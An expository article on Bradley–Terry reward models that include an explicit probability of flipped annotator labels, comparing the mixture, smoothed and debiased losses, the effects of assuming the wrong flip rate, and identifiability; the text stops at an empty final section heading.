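# Bradley–Terry reward models with an explicit chance of flipped labels

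## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and flipped labels

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives each output of an AI system a numerical score, higher for outputs that people like better. Developers train it on comparisons in which an annotator sees two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and picks one. They then use the scores to train another model, often a chatbot, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

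Some recorded preferences are wrong because the annotator clicked the wrong answer or had stopped paying attention. Standard training treats these labels like any others. The alternative is to include the chance that a label was reversed, the flip rate ε, in the probability of every label. This requires only a small change to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from the 1950s.

### From comparisons to scores

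People can find it easier to compare two outputs than to give each an absolute mark. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking three to five seconds per query on average. For chatbots, people compare texts. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons. To build the reward model, the researchers removed the final layer of a language model and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and a response.

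The data contain no target value for that number, only choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952 and which, as Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, point out, Ernst Zermelo had introduced in 1929. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of the two outputs and Δ = r₁ − r₂ for the margin between them. The model assumes that an annotator prefers the first output with probability

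e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. A margin of 1 gives 73%, a margin of 2 gives 88% and a margin of 4 gives 98%. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of how often the stronger one wins.

Training runs the formula in reverse and looks for the scores under which the recorded labels would have been most probable. Let m be the margin signed by the label, that is, the score of the output the annotator chose minus the score of the other. It is positive when the model agrees with the label. Each label then has probability σ(m), and a dataset of independent labels has a probability equal to the product of these terms. Maximum likelihood means choosing the network's weights to make that product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm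 and reversing the sign turns the product into a sum, in which each comparison contributes the logistic loss

−log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

A comparison with m = 2 has a loss of 0.13, one with m = 0 has a loss of 0.69, and one with m = −2 has a loss of 2.13. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this loss as the default objective for learning rewards from pairwise preferences in RLHF, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it logistic regression on reward differences. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. After training, the InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

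Reward modelling differs from chess in how often each item is compared, which matters a good deal when labels are wrong. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast it with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response is compared with another response only once. A single comparison isn't enough to estimate a separate score for each response, so the network has to predict scores from features of the text, and it learns about one pair from other pairs that resemble it. A misclick on the leaderboard is one vote among thousands, but in a reward-modelling dataset it is the only label for its pair.

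### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF as described needs two trained networks, the reward model and the policy, which is the language model whose answers the scores are meant to improve. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that their method, DPO, can do without the reward model by fitting the same Bradley–Terry likelihood directly to the policy.

The derivation starts from what RLHF optimises: the average reward, minus β times a measure of how far the policy π has drifted from a reference policy π₀, typically the language model as it was before preference training. For any given reward r, the best policy under this objective is

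π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) is infeasible in practice because it requires a sum over every possible answer. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. The resulting margin m is computed from the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to the two answers, and it goes into −log σ(m) as before. A DPO-trained policy therefore implies a reward for each answer, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference.

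Any result that depends on a comparison only through m and its label holds for both methods, and researchers have extended work on flipped labels in both directions. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, wrote down the probability of a noisy label for DPO and noted that their approach extends to reward training in RLHF. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, began with the reward model and then substituted the DPO margin. The two methods are equivalent only in their likelihood, though. RLHF still has a reinforcement learning stage after the reward is fitted, and errors in the reward can have different effects there.

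### Two sources of contrary labels

The Bradley–Terry model treats choices as random, so a label can favour the lower-scoring answer. If answer A truly scores four points above answer B (Δ = 4), the model gives B a probability of σ(−4), or 1.8%, of being preferred. Such labels are common when margins are small. For one experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the researchers drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them went against the noiseless ordering, although none were flips in the sense used here.

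The randomness in the Bradley–Terry model fades as the reward margin grows, but human slips do not. The 2017 robot and Atari work already allowed for this, on the grounds that raters have a constant probability of error which "doesn't decay to 0" however extreme the difference in reward. A rater can press the wrong button just as easily when one answer is excellent and the other is gibberish. In the two-stage process Xu and colleagues describe, the annotator first forms a choice according to the Bradley–Terry model, and then something external, such as a distraction, may reverse it before it is recorded.

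With a flip rate of 5%, a contrary label at Δ = 4 can arise in two ways. The annotator intends B and the record is faithful (0.95 × 1.8% = 1.7%), or the annotator intends A and a flip intervenes (0.05 × 98.2% = 4.9%). The total is 6.6%, more than three times the plain model's figure. The gap widens quickly with the margin:

| Margin Δ | Contrary labels, no flips | Contrary labels, 5% flips | Share of those that are flips |
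|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% | 13% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 15.7% | 28% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.6% | 74% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 99% |

Flipped labels hardly matter at a margin of 1, where most contrary labels come from close comparisons, but at a margin of 8 practically every such label is a mistake.

Simulations can separate the two sources of noise because the experimenter controls both. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a set of simulated annotators for testing algorithms that learn from preferences. One chooses at random according to Bradley–Terry, and its labels are never flipped. Another always chooses the output with the higher true reward, but its label is flipped 10% of the time.

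With real people the sources arrive mixed. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that figure alone cannot settle how much of the disagreement was taste, how much was close calls and how much was error. Asking the same person twice removes differences of taste, but the ambiguity survives. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side in 58.6% of the cases they had first called "slightly" better and in 73.9% of those they had called "much" better. The second figure is what one would see if people made fresh Bradley–Terry draws on pairs where the better answer wins about 85% of the time, with no flips. It is also what one would see if every pair had an enormous margin and 15% of labels were flipped. (The samples are small, 29 and 46 comparisons, so neither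 number deserves much weight.)

The randomness in the Bradley–Terry model has more than one interpretation. In the account Sun and colleagues spell out, each annotator deterministically adds a private bias to the score of each output and picks the one with the higher total, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. If those biases are stable, the same annotator should never change their choice when shown a pair again, and any reversal would need another explanation. Sun and colleagues add that one can also derive the model with the randomness inside each act of choosing. Both interpretations give the same probability for a single label, but under the second, a reversal can come from the Bradley–Terry randomness itself.

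### The flip channel

The simplest model of the second stage treats the path from intention to record as a noisy wire. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses the name "flip channel" for it. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability of the label that ended up in the record, then the probability of actually recording it is

(1−ε)p + ε(1−p) = ε + (1−2ε)p.

The first term covers a choice whose label was not flipped, and the second covers the opposite choice with its label flipped. Replacing p with σ(m) gives the flip mixture likelihood.

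This channel rests on some strong assumptions. Flips are symmetric, so an intended A is as likely to become B as an intended B is to become A. The flip rate is the same for every pair, even when the answers are long or difficult, and flips are independent of one another. The rate ε is also assumed to be below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every label has a probability of 50% whatever the scores, so the data carry no information about them. Above 1/2, most labels would be flipped, and negating every score while replacing ε with 1−ε would give identical probabilities.

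Independence is the easiest of these assumptions to doubt. An annotator who misreads the instructions all afternoon produces a long run of flips in the same direction. Rankings can also produce related flips, since accidentally placing the best of nine responses last reverses eight comparisons at once. Xu and colleagues reject the fixed rate, calling it "ungrounded" to suppose that errors have nothing to do with the content, and let ε vary with features such as response length.

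The assumption of symmetric flips has also drawn criticism. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotations express no preference, and that others follow surface wording or the order of presentation. In their analysis of two datasets, the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, and excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Symmetric flips at a rate below 1/2 move the expected vote towards an even split but never past it. A small panel's majority can still reverse by chance, and these were harm ratings, not comparisons, but a shift of that size suggests that something other than independent flips affected the data. The symmetric channel describes misclicks and brief lapses of attention fairly well, but is a poor description of annotators who share a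 misunderstanding.

### Answering at random

Several fields describe the same noise with a different story. With probability a the annotator does not judge at all and answers at random; otherwise the Bradley–Terry model applies. The probability of the recorded label is then

a/2 + (1−a)σ(m).

With ε = a/2, this becomes ε + (1−2ε)σ(m), which is the flip mixture again. Answering at random with probability a is the same as flipping with probability a/2, because half of the random answers pick the intended output anyway. No number of labels could distinguish the two explanations. Clicking the left-hand answer every time has the same effect as answering at random, provided the interface shuffles which answer appears on the left.

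*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* assumed a 10% chance of a uniformly random response, which is a 5% flip rate and gives exactly the numbers in the table above. Jerdee and Newman use the random-answer form for games and animal hierarchies. They call the parameter *a* the "luck" in a contest, which ranges from 0 for chess to 1 for roulette, and *a* = 1 corresponds to ε = 1/2. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) borrowed this form for choices made by language models, which sometimes decline to judge a moral dilemma and state that they are picking at random.

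The factor of two is easy to miss when comparing numbers from different papers. In psychophysics, the study of how perception responds to physical stimuli, researchers call these errors lapses. *Psychophysical measurements in children* says that a lapse rate of 5% lowers the best attainable accuracy to 97.5%, so its lapse rate is a. *Increased influence of prior choices on perceptual decisions in autism* fits the curve λ + (1−2λ)F, where F is the error-free curve, so its lapse rate λ is ε. A 5% lapse rate in the first paper is therefore equivalent to a 2.5% lapse rate in the second.

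### The cost of one confidently wrong label

Even a few per cent of bad labels can do harm, because the logistic loss has no upper limit on the penalty for a single label. When m is large and negative, log(1 + e^(−m)) is almost exactly −m, so the penalty grows in step with the margin. At a margin of 4, a label that agrees with the model adds 0.018 to the loss and one that contradicts it adds 4.02, as much as about 220 agreeing labels together. At a margin of 10, a contradicting label adds 10. The plain model gives such a label a probability of 1 in 22,000, but with 5% flips it occurs once in 20.

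The gradient, which determines how far each comparison moves the network in training, has the same bias. Its weight is σ(−m), which is close to 1 for a label the model confidently contradicts and close to 0 for one it already fits. Rafailov and colleagues present this weighting as a strength of DPO because it concentrates training on pairs the policy still orders wrongly. That is sensible when the labels are clean. But a flipped label on an obvious pair gets the same high weight as a real mistake by the model, and that weight grows as the model improves.

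When many similar pairs share the same true margin, the plain fit settles at the score difference that matches the observed proportion of choices. With 5% flips and a true margin of 4, labels favour the better answer 93.4% of the time, so the fitted margin is 2.65. A true margin of 1 shrinks much less, to 0.89. The fitted margin cannot exceed log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, however large the true margin is, so the plain model most understates the differences that people would find easiest to judge. When a mislabelled pair has no close neighbours in the data, a large network may instead learn the wrong label and score the worse answer higher. The flip mixture likelihood limits the influence of such a label because it never gives a label a probability below ε.

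## The likelihood with a fixed flip rate

Suppose a developer knows the flip rate ε, or at least settles on a value before training starts. Only the reward model is then left to learn, and the change to the standard procedure is small. In place of the logistic loss −log σ(m), each comparison contributes the negative logarithm of the flip mixture likelihood:

−log[ε + (1−2ε)σ(m)].

Researchers also use two simpler losses with a fixed ε, the smoothed loss and the debiased loss. Like the negative log-likelihood, both reduce to the logistic loss when ε = 0. The three losses differ most on labels to which the reward model assigns very low probability, which are also the labels most likely to be flipped.

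### The mixture loss and its pull

When the model's prediction strongly agrees with a label, σ(m) is close to 1 and the mixture loss approaches −log(1−ε), which is 0.05 at a flip rate of 5%. When the prediction strongly disagrees, σ(m) is close to 0 and the loss levels off at −log ε, which is 3.00 at the same flip rate. At m = −10, the logistic loss is 10.0 and still rising as m falls, while the mixture loss is within 0.001 of its limit.

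Training responds to the slope of the loss, not its height. Call the slope with its sign reversed the pull: it measures how hard one label pushes the margin towards agreement with that label. For the logistic loss the pull is σ(−m). For the mixture, it helps to write the likelihood as a fraction:

ε + (1−2ε)σ(m) = [ε + (1−ε)e^m] / (1 + e^m).

Let L = log((1−ε)/ε), the log-odds that a label is faithful before anyone looks at the outputs. At ε = 0.05, L is 2.94. Taking the negative logarithm of the fraction and differentiating gives

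pull = σ(m+L) − σ(m) = σ(−m) − σ(−m−L).

The second term, σ(−m−L), is the probability that the label is a flip, given the model's current scores. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a label is faithful are the prior odds, (1−ε)/ε, times e^m, the ratio of the probabilities that the model gives to the label and to its reverse. The probability that the label is faithful is therefore σ(m+L), which leaves σ(−m−L) for a flip. A label's pull under the mixture loss is its ordinary pull minus this flip probability. At m = −4 and ε = 0.05, the ordinary pull is 0.98, the probability of a flip is 0.74, and the difference is 0.24.

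The two terms nearly cancel at both extremes. A label has little pull when the model already fits it, because there is nothing left to correct, and when the model strongly contradicts it, because the label is almost certainly flipped. The pull peaks at m = −L/2, where the two sigmoid curves are equally far from their midpoints. At ε = 0.05, it peaks at 0.63 when m = −1.47. At m = −2.94, a flip is as likely as not and the pull is 0.45, the same as at m = 0. At m = −8, the pull is 0.006.

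With a higher assumed flip rate, a label's pull starts to fade at a smaller disagreement with the model. At ε = 0.01 the pull peaks at m = −2.30 with a height of 0.82, and at ε = 0.20 it peaks at m = −0.69 with a height of 0.33.

### Loss of convexity

The fading pull makes the mixture loss non-convex. The logistic loss is convex in m, but the mixture loss is convex only above m = −L/2. Below that point it is concave and levels off towards its upper bound. If the reward is a linear function of some features, the logistic loss over a whole dataset is also convex in the weights, so any minimum that gradient descent finds is the lowest one. The mixture loss need not be convex in the weights, and it can have several separate minima.

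The problem appears even in a reward model with a single weight θ and four comparisons. In one comparison the outputs differ by 10 units of the feature, and the label favours the output with more of it. In the other three they differ by 1 unit, and the labels favour the output with less. At ε = 0.05 the total mixture loss has a minimum of 2.53 near θ = 0.17, but gradient descent from θ = −0.6 moves towards minus infinity, where the loss approaches 3.15. On that side, the 10-unit label is almost certainly flipped according to the model, so that comparison has very little effect on the gradient. With the logistic loss, gradient descent reaches its only minimum from any starting point.

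Tibshirani (2013), in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*, notes that an earlier logistic regression with flip probabilities had local optima, so it took 20 training runs to get its results on 62 tissue samples. Her method keeps the problem convex by giving each example its own shift in log-odds and penalizing the shifts so that most stay at zero.

For a neural network the loss isn't convex in the weights anyway, so losing convexity matters less. But the fading pull still matters, because it applies to the model's mistakes as well as the annotators'. Suppose many similar pairs have a true margin of 8, but the network assigns them a margin of −8. About 95% of the labels contradict it. Their average pull towards the right answer is 0.95 under the logistic loss and 0.006 under the mixture loss, about 170 times weaker. The pull is still in the right direction, but recovery could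 take longer than the training run.

The result of training therefore depends a good deal on where it starts. A new reward model usually begins with margins near zero, where every label has a pull of about 0.45 and none seems especially likely to be flipped. Some labels start to look flipped only as the model becomes confident. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison its own flip probability and starts from an ordinary DPO fit, so that training reaches a solution that treats most labels as correct.

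### From Copas to reward models

The mixture is older than reward modelling. In 1988, Copas published a model for yes-or-no data that allows for a small number of misrecorded responses, with methods for estimating the model and diagnosing suspicious cases. In *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, Hung, Jou and Huang (2016) describe the model as having one constant flip probability, equal in both directions, with the regression coefficients solved for at any given value of that probability. If the explanatory variables are the differences between the features of two outputs, the model's likelihood is exactly the flip mixture likelihood for a linear reward model.

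Hung and colleagues also object that correct labels lose weight along with flipped ones. They write each example's contribution as a weight times a residual, and the weight shrinks at large margins whether or not the label agrees with the model. But the residual makes up for most of the lost weight, because the gap it measures, between the label and the noise-adjusted probability, never falls below ε. At m = 4 and ε = 0.05, an agreeing label has a pull of 0.0170 under the mixture loss and 0.0180 under the logistic loss. Their stronger objection is that the fit is sensitive to a wrong flip probability. They offer an alternative measure of fit that needs no flip probability. With symmetric flips and a strong enough setting, its estimates converge on the true coefficients even if the flip rate varies from case to case, though they are less precise than maximum likelihood estimates on clean data.

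*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) brought the idea to deep reward learning, with experiments on simulated robots and Atari games. It assumed a 10% chance of a random answer (ε = 0.05) because human error does not fall to zero at large margins. The paper lists the term among several modifications that helped in early experiments. Its ablations remove the ensemble of reward models, remove regularisation and choose queries at random, among other changes, but none removes the error term, so there is no published figure for how much the term contributed.

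A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) kept this correction in a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They replaced the Bradley–Terry probability P with 0.9P + 0.05, which is the flip mixture at ε = 0.05. Their stated reason was slightly different. They had at most 6,800 labels per run and wanted to stop the reward model from overfitting to labels that might be wrong. They reported that their human annotators made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time, so the assumed flip rate of 5% was at the bottom of the observed range. Some of those mistakes may have been close calls rather than flips, in which case 5% was closer to the true flip rate.

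*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which shares three authors with the 2017 paper, continued this line of work with language models but dropped the term. Annotators chose the best of four texts, and the loss was the four-way version of the plain Bradley–Terry loss, with no allowance for error. Ziegler and colleagues give no reason for the change. Cleaner labels can't explain it, because on these four-way choices the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired annotators 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model for only a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, which offers some protection against memorising individual wrong labels. The reward model for InstructGPT and the original version of DPO also use the plain loss.

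One direct test suggests that leaving out the flip rate may have done little harm. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) fitted several models of choice to 1,812 human preferences and measured how well they predicted held-out answers. To the researchers' surprise, adding a constant chance of a random response, with starting values of 1%, 10% and 50%, brought no improvement. This would be expected if flips were rare, but also if few pairs had large score differences, because when the difference is small, the mixture is almost indistinguishable from a plain Bradley–Terry model with a slightly smaller difference.

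### The smoothed loss

Flip rates returned to preference training for language models mostly through two other losses, the smoothed loss and the debiased loss. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the smoothed loss from the mixture and propose the debiased loss as an alternative to both the mixture and the smoothed loss.

The smoothed loss follows from Jensen's inequality. Because the negative logarithm is a convex function, its value at an average is never more than the average of its values:

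−log[(1−ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)] ≤ −(1−ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

The left side is the mixture loss, and the right side is the smoothed loss, which gives most of each comparison's weight to the recorded label and a little to the reversed one. Eric Mitchell proposed the smoothed loss for DPO in a 2023 technical note, calling it conservative DPO, and other researchers have trained RLHF reward models with it. It resembles label smoothing, a common way to keep classifiers from becoming overconfident.

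The smoothed loss is an upper bound on the mixture loss, exact at m = 0 and loose elsewhere. At ε = 0.05 and m = −4, the mixture loss is 2.72 and the smoothed loss is 3.82. At m = −10, they are 2.99 and 9.50. The smoothed loss has no ceiling as m falls, so it loses the mixture loss's protection against labels that conflict with a confident prediction.

A short identity explains what remains. The loss for the reversed label, −log σ(−m), equals the loss for the recorded one plus m. Substituting this gives

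smoothed loss = −log σ(m) + εm.

Smoothing therefore adds a small linear penalty on the margin to the logistic loss, which reduces the pull of every label by ε regardless of the model's prediction. Once a margin passes L, the penalty outweighs the ordinary pull and training pushes the margin back down, even if the label agrees with the model's prediction. For a pair with a single label, the best margin is exactly L, or 2.94 at ε = 0.05. This finite optimum can be useful in itself when each pair appears only once, since the best margin for such a pair is infinite under both the logistic loss and the mixture loss.

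### The debiased loss

The debiased loss comes from a different requirement. Write ℓ(m) for the logistic loss, and look for a function ℓ* whose average over possible flips is the loss the clean label would have had:

(1−ε)ℓ*(m) + εℓ*(−m) = ℓ(m).

The same equation has to hold with m replaced by −m. That makes two linear equations in two unknowns, and the solution is

ℓ*(m) = [(1−ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1−2ε) = −log σ(m) − [ε/(1−2ε)]m.

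Debiasing subtracts the reversed label's loss, whereas smoothing adds it. For a clean label with m = 4 and a flip rate of 5%, the logistic loss would be 0.018. The debiased loss is −0.204 if the label arrives intact and 4.240 if it arrives flipped. Weighted by 0.95 and 0.05, these average to the clean-label loss of 0.018. But their standard deviation is 0.97, so the correction works only when averaged over many labels.

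Luo and colleagues also describe the mixture as the exact likelihood when the flip rate is known, the smoothed loss as an upper bound on the mixture loss, and the debiased loss as an unbiased correction. The pulls of the three losses at ε = 0.05 are as follows.

| Loss | Pull on the margin | m = −8 | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | σ(−m) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Mixture | σ(−m) − σ(−m−L) | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
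| Smoothed | σ(−m) − ε | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Debiased | σ(−m) + ε/(1−2ε) | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The debiased loss makes the labels most likely to be flipped, those that contradict the fitted margin, pull harder than they do under the plain loss. With a true margin of 4 and 5% flips, labels favour the better answer by about 14 to 1, so for a fit to settle at the true margin, one contradicting label must pull as hard as 14 agreeing ones. Under the plain loss it pulls as hard as 55, which drags the fitted margin down to 2.65. The mixture loss restores the ratio of 14 by weakening the contradicting label's pull from 0.98 to 0.24. The debiased loss restores it by strengthening each agreeing label's pull from 0.018 to 0.074. Its correction does not depend on whether a label is flipped, so it adds the same amount to the pull of contradicting labels. Chowdhury and colleagues accept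 that their updates move more aggressively in the wrong direction on flipped labels, but argue that the average update still moves in the right direction, and faster, because flips are the minority.

The constant that debiasing adds to the gradient also leaves the loss with no lower bound. As m grows, −log σ(m) approaches zero while −[ε/(1−2ε)]m keeps falling, so the loss on an agreeing label goes to minus infinity. If a pair has only one label and nothing limits its margin, training can keep lowering the loss by widening that margin. Most pairs in a reward-modelling dataset have only one label, and a large network has some freedom to set their margins separately. The same can then happen with a wrong label that the network manages to fit. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by assuming bounded parameters and bounded network outputs. In practice, the limit has to come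 from regularisation, early stopping, or the fact that similar pairs share weights and some of their labels disagree.

The debiased loss has some advantages over the mixture. It differs from the logistic loss only by a term proportional to m, so it has the same curvature and stays convex for linear rewards. It also doesn't give less weight to labels that conflict with the model's predictions, so those labels can still correct a model that starts out confidently wrong. The derivation doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, and Chowdhury and colleagues apply the same formula to methods that use a hinge loss or a squared loss instead of the logistic loss.

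They also list as a drawback that the mixture loss is biased, meaning that its average over flips is not the clean logistic loss. The loss is biased in this sense, but that doesn't imply that the fitted scores are biased. The mixture loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded labels, so if the model and the flip rate are right, its population average is lowest at the true margins.

### A worked example

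If people intend the better answer 90% of the time in one pair, or in a large group of pairs with the same margin, the true margin is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. With 5% flips, the recorded labels favour the better answer with probability 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86. Given unlimited labels, each loss converges as follows.

The plain loss matches the recorded proportion, so σ(Δ) = 0.86 and the fitted margin is 1.82.

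The mixture loss is minimized when 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ) = 0.86, so σ(Δ) = 0.9 and Δ = 2.20, the true margin. The debiased loss also gives 2.20, because its average over the recorded labels equals the average logistic loss over the clean labels.

The smoothed loss mixes each label with its reverse, so its target is 0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.824, and the fitted margin is 1.54. This is further from the true margin than the plain fit's margin, which ignores the flips, because the annotators have already flipped 5% of the labels and the loss in effect flips another 5%. At this flip rate, the smoothed margin cannot exceed 2.25 however large the true margin is, compared with a limit of 2.94 for the plain fit.

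The smoothed loss therefore acts as regularisation that strengthens as ε grows, and it does not correct for flips even though it contains the flip rate. It may still help a network that would otherwise fit each wrong label exactly, but only experiments can show whether it does. All four fits agree on which answer is better, so the choice of loss matters here only if the scores are used for more than ranking, as when another model trains on them. Flips shrink large margins much more than small ones. In RLHF, no single value of β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, can undo this. If all margins shrank by the same factor, the effect would be the same as raising β, and lowering β would undo it.

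### Assuming the wrong rate

The calculation so far used the correct rate. If the true rate is 5% and the developer assumes a different one, ε′, the mixture fit solves

σ(Δ) = (0.86 − ε′) / (1 − 2ε′).

The table gives the result for the same pair. The debiased fit is identical to the mixture fit in every row.

| Assumed flip rate | Mixture or debiased margin | Smoothed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
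| 0.02 | 1.95 | 1.70 |
| 0.05 (true) | 2.20 | 1.54 |
| 0.10 | 2.94 | 1.31 |
| 0.13 | 4.29 | 1.19 |
| 0.15 | infinite | 1.11 |

Assuming too high a flip rate can do much more harm than assuming one that is too low. If the assumed rate is too low, the fitted margin falls between the plain fit and the true margin, so even a small correction helps. If it is too high, the fitted margin overshoots the true margin, slightly at first and then without limit. On this pair, the mixture does worse than the plain loss once the assumed rate passes about 8%. At 14%, the assumed flips account for every contrary label, so the best fit implies that people never intend to choose the worse answer, and from that rate upward no finite margin maximizes the likelihood.

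If the assumed flip rate is too high, the most lopsided pairs are the first to get infinite fitted margins. With a true rate of 5% and an assumed rate of 10%, a true margin of 1 is fitted as 1.15, which is harmless. But any true margin above 2.83 is fitted as infinite, because more than 90% of the labels then agree, and a 10% flip rate allows at most 90%. In a real network, shared weights and regularisation keep the scores finite, and under the mixture loss the gradient from agreeing labels shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. The score differences still come out too large, most of all on the easiest pairs. Under the debiased loss that gradient doesn't shrink to zero, so only the shared weights and regularisation limit the margins.

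Luo and colleagues measured the effect of assuming too high a flip rate in a simulation with a linear reward and no flips. They scored each method by the distance between the estimated and true weights, divided by the length of the true weights. The error was 0.162 for the ordinary logistic fit, 0.311 for the likelihood of Copas and 0.445 for the debiased loss. With unlimited data and the same assumed rate, the last two would agree on a single pair like the one above, so the difference between them probably reflects limited data and the debiased loss's gradient, which never fades to zero. Copas had similarly observed in 1988 that fitting procedures that resist outliers tended to produce larger coefficients than ordinary maximum likelihood, and he took this as a sign that they needed a correction towards zero.

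It is therefore safer to guess low. Someone who believes the flip rate lies between 2% and 10% risks less by assuming 2% than by assuming 10%. For the pair above, with a true rate of 5%, the errors are 0.25 and 0.75 respectively. With the smoothed loss, a higher assumed rate only shrinks the margins further, and nothing diverges. This may be part of its appeal to developers who have no good estimate of the rate.

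### Choosing a value

The easiest way to choose a value is to reuse one from earlier work. Ibarz and colleagues kept the 2017 paper's 10% chance of a random answer for a similar task, in which six of their nine games were the same. That number may not be right for other tasks, such as judging long technical answers, where annotators may slip more often than on clips that last a second or two.

Sometimes the flip rate is known because software does the flipping. In a privacy scheme called randomised response, the software reverses each answer with a set probability before storing it, so nobody can be sure from the record what a particular person chose. With a privacy budget of b, where a smaller budget means stronger privacy, the flip rate is 1/(1 + e^b), and L equals b. A budget of 1 gives a flip rate of 26.9% and a budget of 3 gives 4.7%. This rate covers only the flips made by the software.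 If people also make mistakes 5% of the time, a budget of 1 produces a total flip rate of 29.2%, a little less than the sum of the two rates because a mistake and a reversal sometimes cancel. Experimenters who add flips to an existing dataset likewise know the rate they added but not the rate that was already there.

The remaining option is to choose ε by cross-validation, training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate in their proofs but recommend cross-validation in practice. The held-out labels normally contain flips too, and how much this matters depends on the score the developer uses to compare the values.

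Accuracy is still fairly reliable for comparing models when some validation labels are flipped. If a model agrees with a share A of the labels before flipping, it agrees on average with ε + (1−2ε)A of them afterwards, so the better model still tends to score higher. However, a lead of 2 percentage points shrinks to 1.8 at a flip rate of 5% and to 0.4 at 40%, and detecting a lead that small would take a very large validation set. In Tibshirani's simulations, errors in the held-out data largely did not interfere with choosing the strength of her penalty, which plays a similar role to a flip rate. She adds that a developer with some idea of the noise level can use it to narrow the search, for instance by excluding settings that mark more than 15% of the examples as errors.

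However, accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, so inflated margins barely affect it. They do affect the held-out loss, but only the mixture loss allows a fair comparison between rates, because only the mixture assigns the two possible labels probabilities that add up to one. For any model whose margins are positive on average, the debiased loss falls as the assumed rate rises, because of the term it subtracts, so picking the lowest loss would always lead to a higher rate. The smoothed loss rises with the assumed rate, so picking the lowest would always lead to a rate of zero. The held-out logistic loss doesn't work either, since it is lowest for margins that match the noisy proportions, such as 1.82 in the worked example.

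Even the held-out mixture loss can distinguish between assumed flip rates only with the right kind of data. It cannot do so on the worked pair, because every assumed rate from zero up to 14% reproduces the 86% exactly, each with a different margin.

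## What comparisons can reveal about the flip rate

Labels comparing the same two outputs can establish only one number, the probability q that a label favours the first output, no matter how many people provide them, but the flip mixture has two unknowns, ε and Δ. That is why every assumed rate up to 14% fitted the worked pair. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues recount the same result from the general study of misrecorded data, that binomial data (counts of yes and no with one fixed probability behind them) contain no information about the rate of misclassification. The flip rate ε is not identifiable from comparisons of a single pair, meaning that other parameter values give the same probabilities for all possible data.

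Estimating the flip rate ε requires several pairs whose margins constrain one another, as they do when each margin is a difference between scores. If A scores two points above B, and B scores two above C, then A must score four above C. With flipped labels, the margins inferred from comparisons no longer add up this way, but the discrepancy is noticeable only when the margins are large.

### Flips and the scale of the reward

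Near Δ = 0 the logistic curve is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, so

q ≈ 1/2 + (1−2ε)Δ/4.

For close pairs, q depends almost entirely on the product (1−2ε)Δ. A margin of 0.2 with 10% flips gives almost the same q as a margin of 0.16 with none. In a dataset of close pairs, people who often slip therefore look just like people who never slip but have weaker preferences. Estimating ε requires letting the reward's scale vary too. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* held the fitted reward fixed except for its scale, then estimated that scale together with the flip rate.

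### A three-item example

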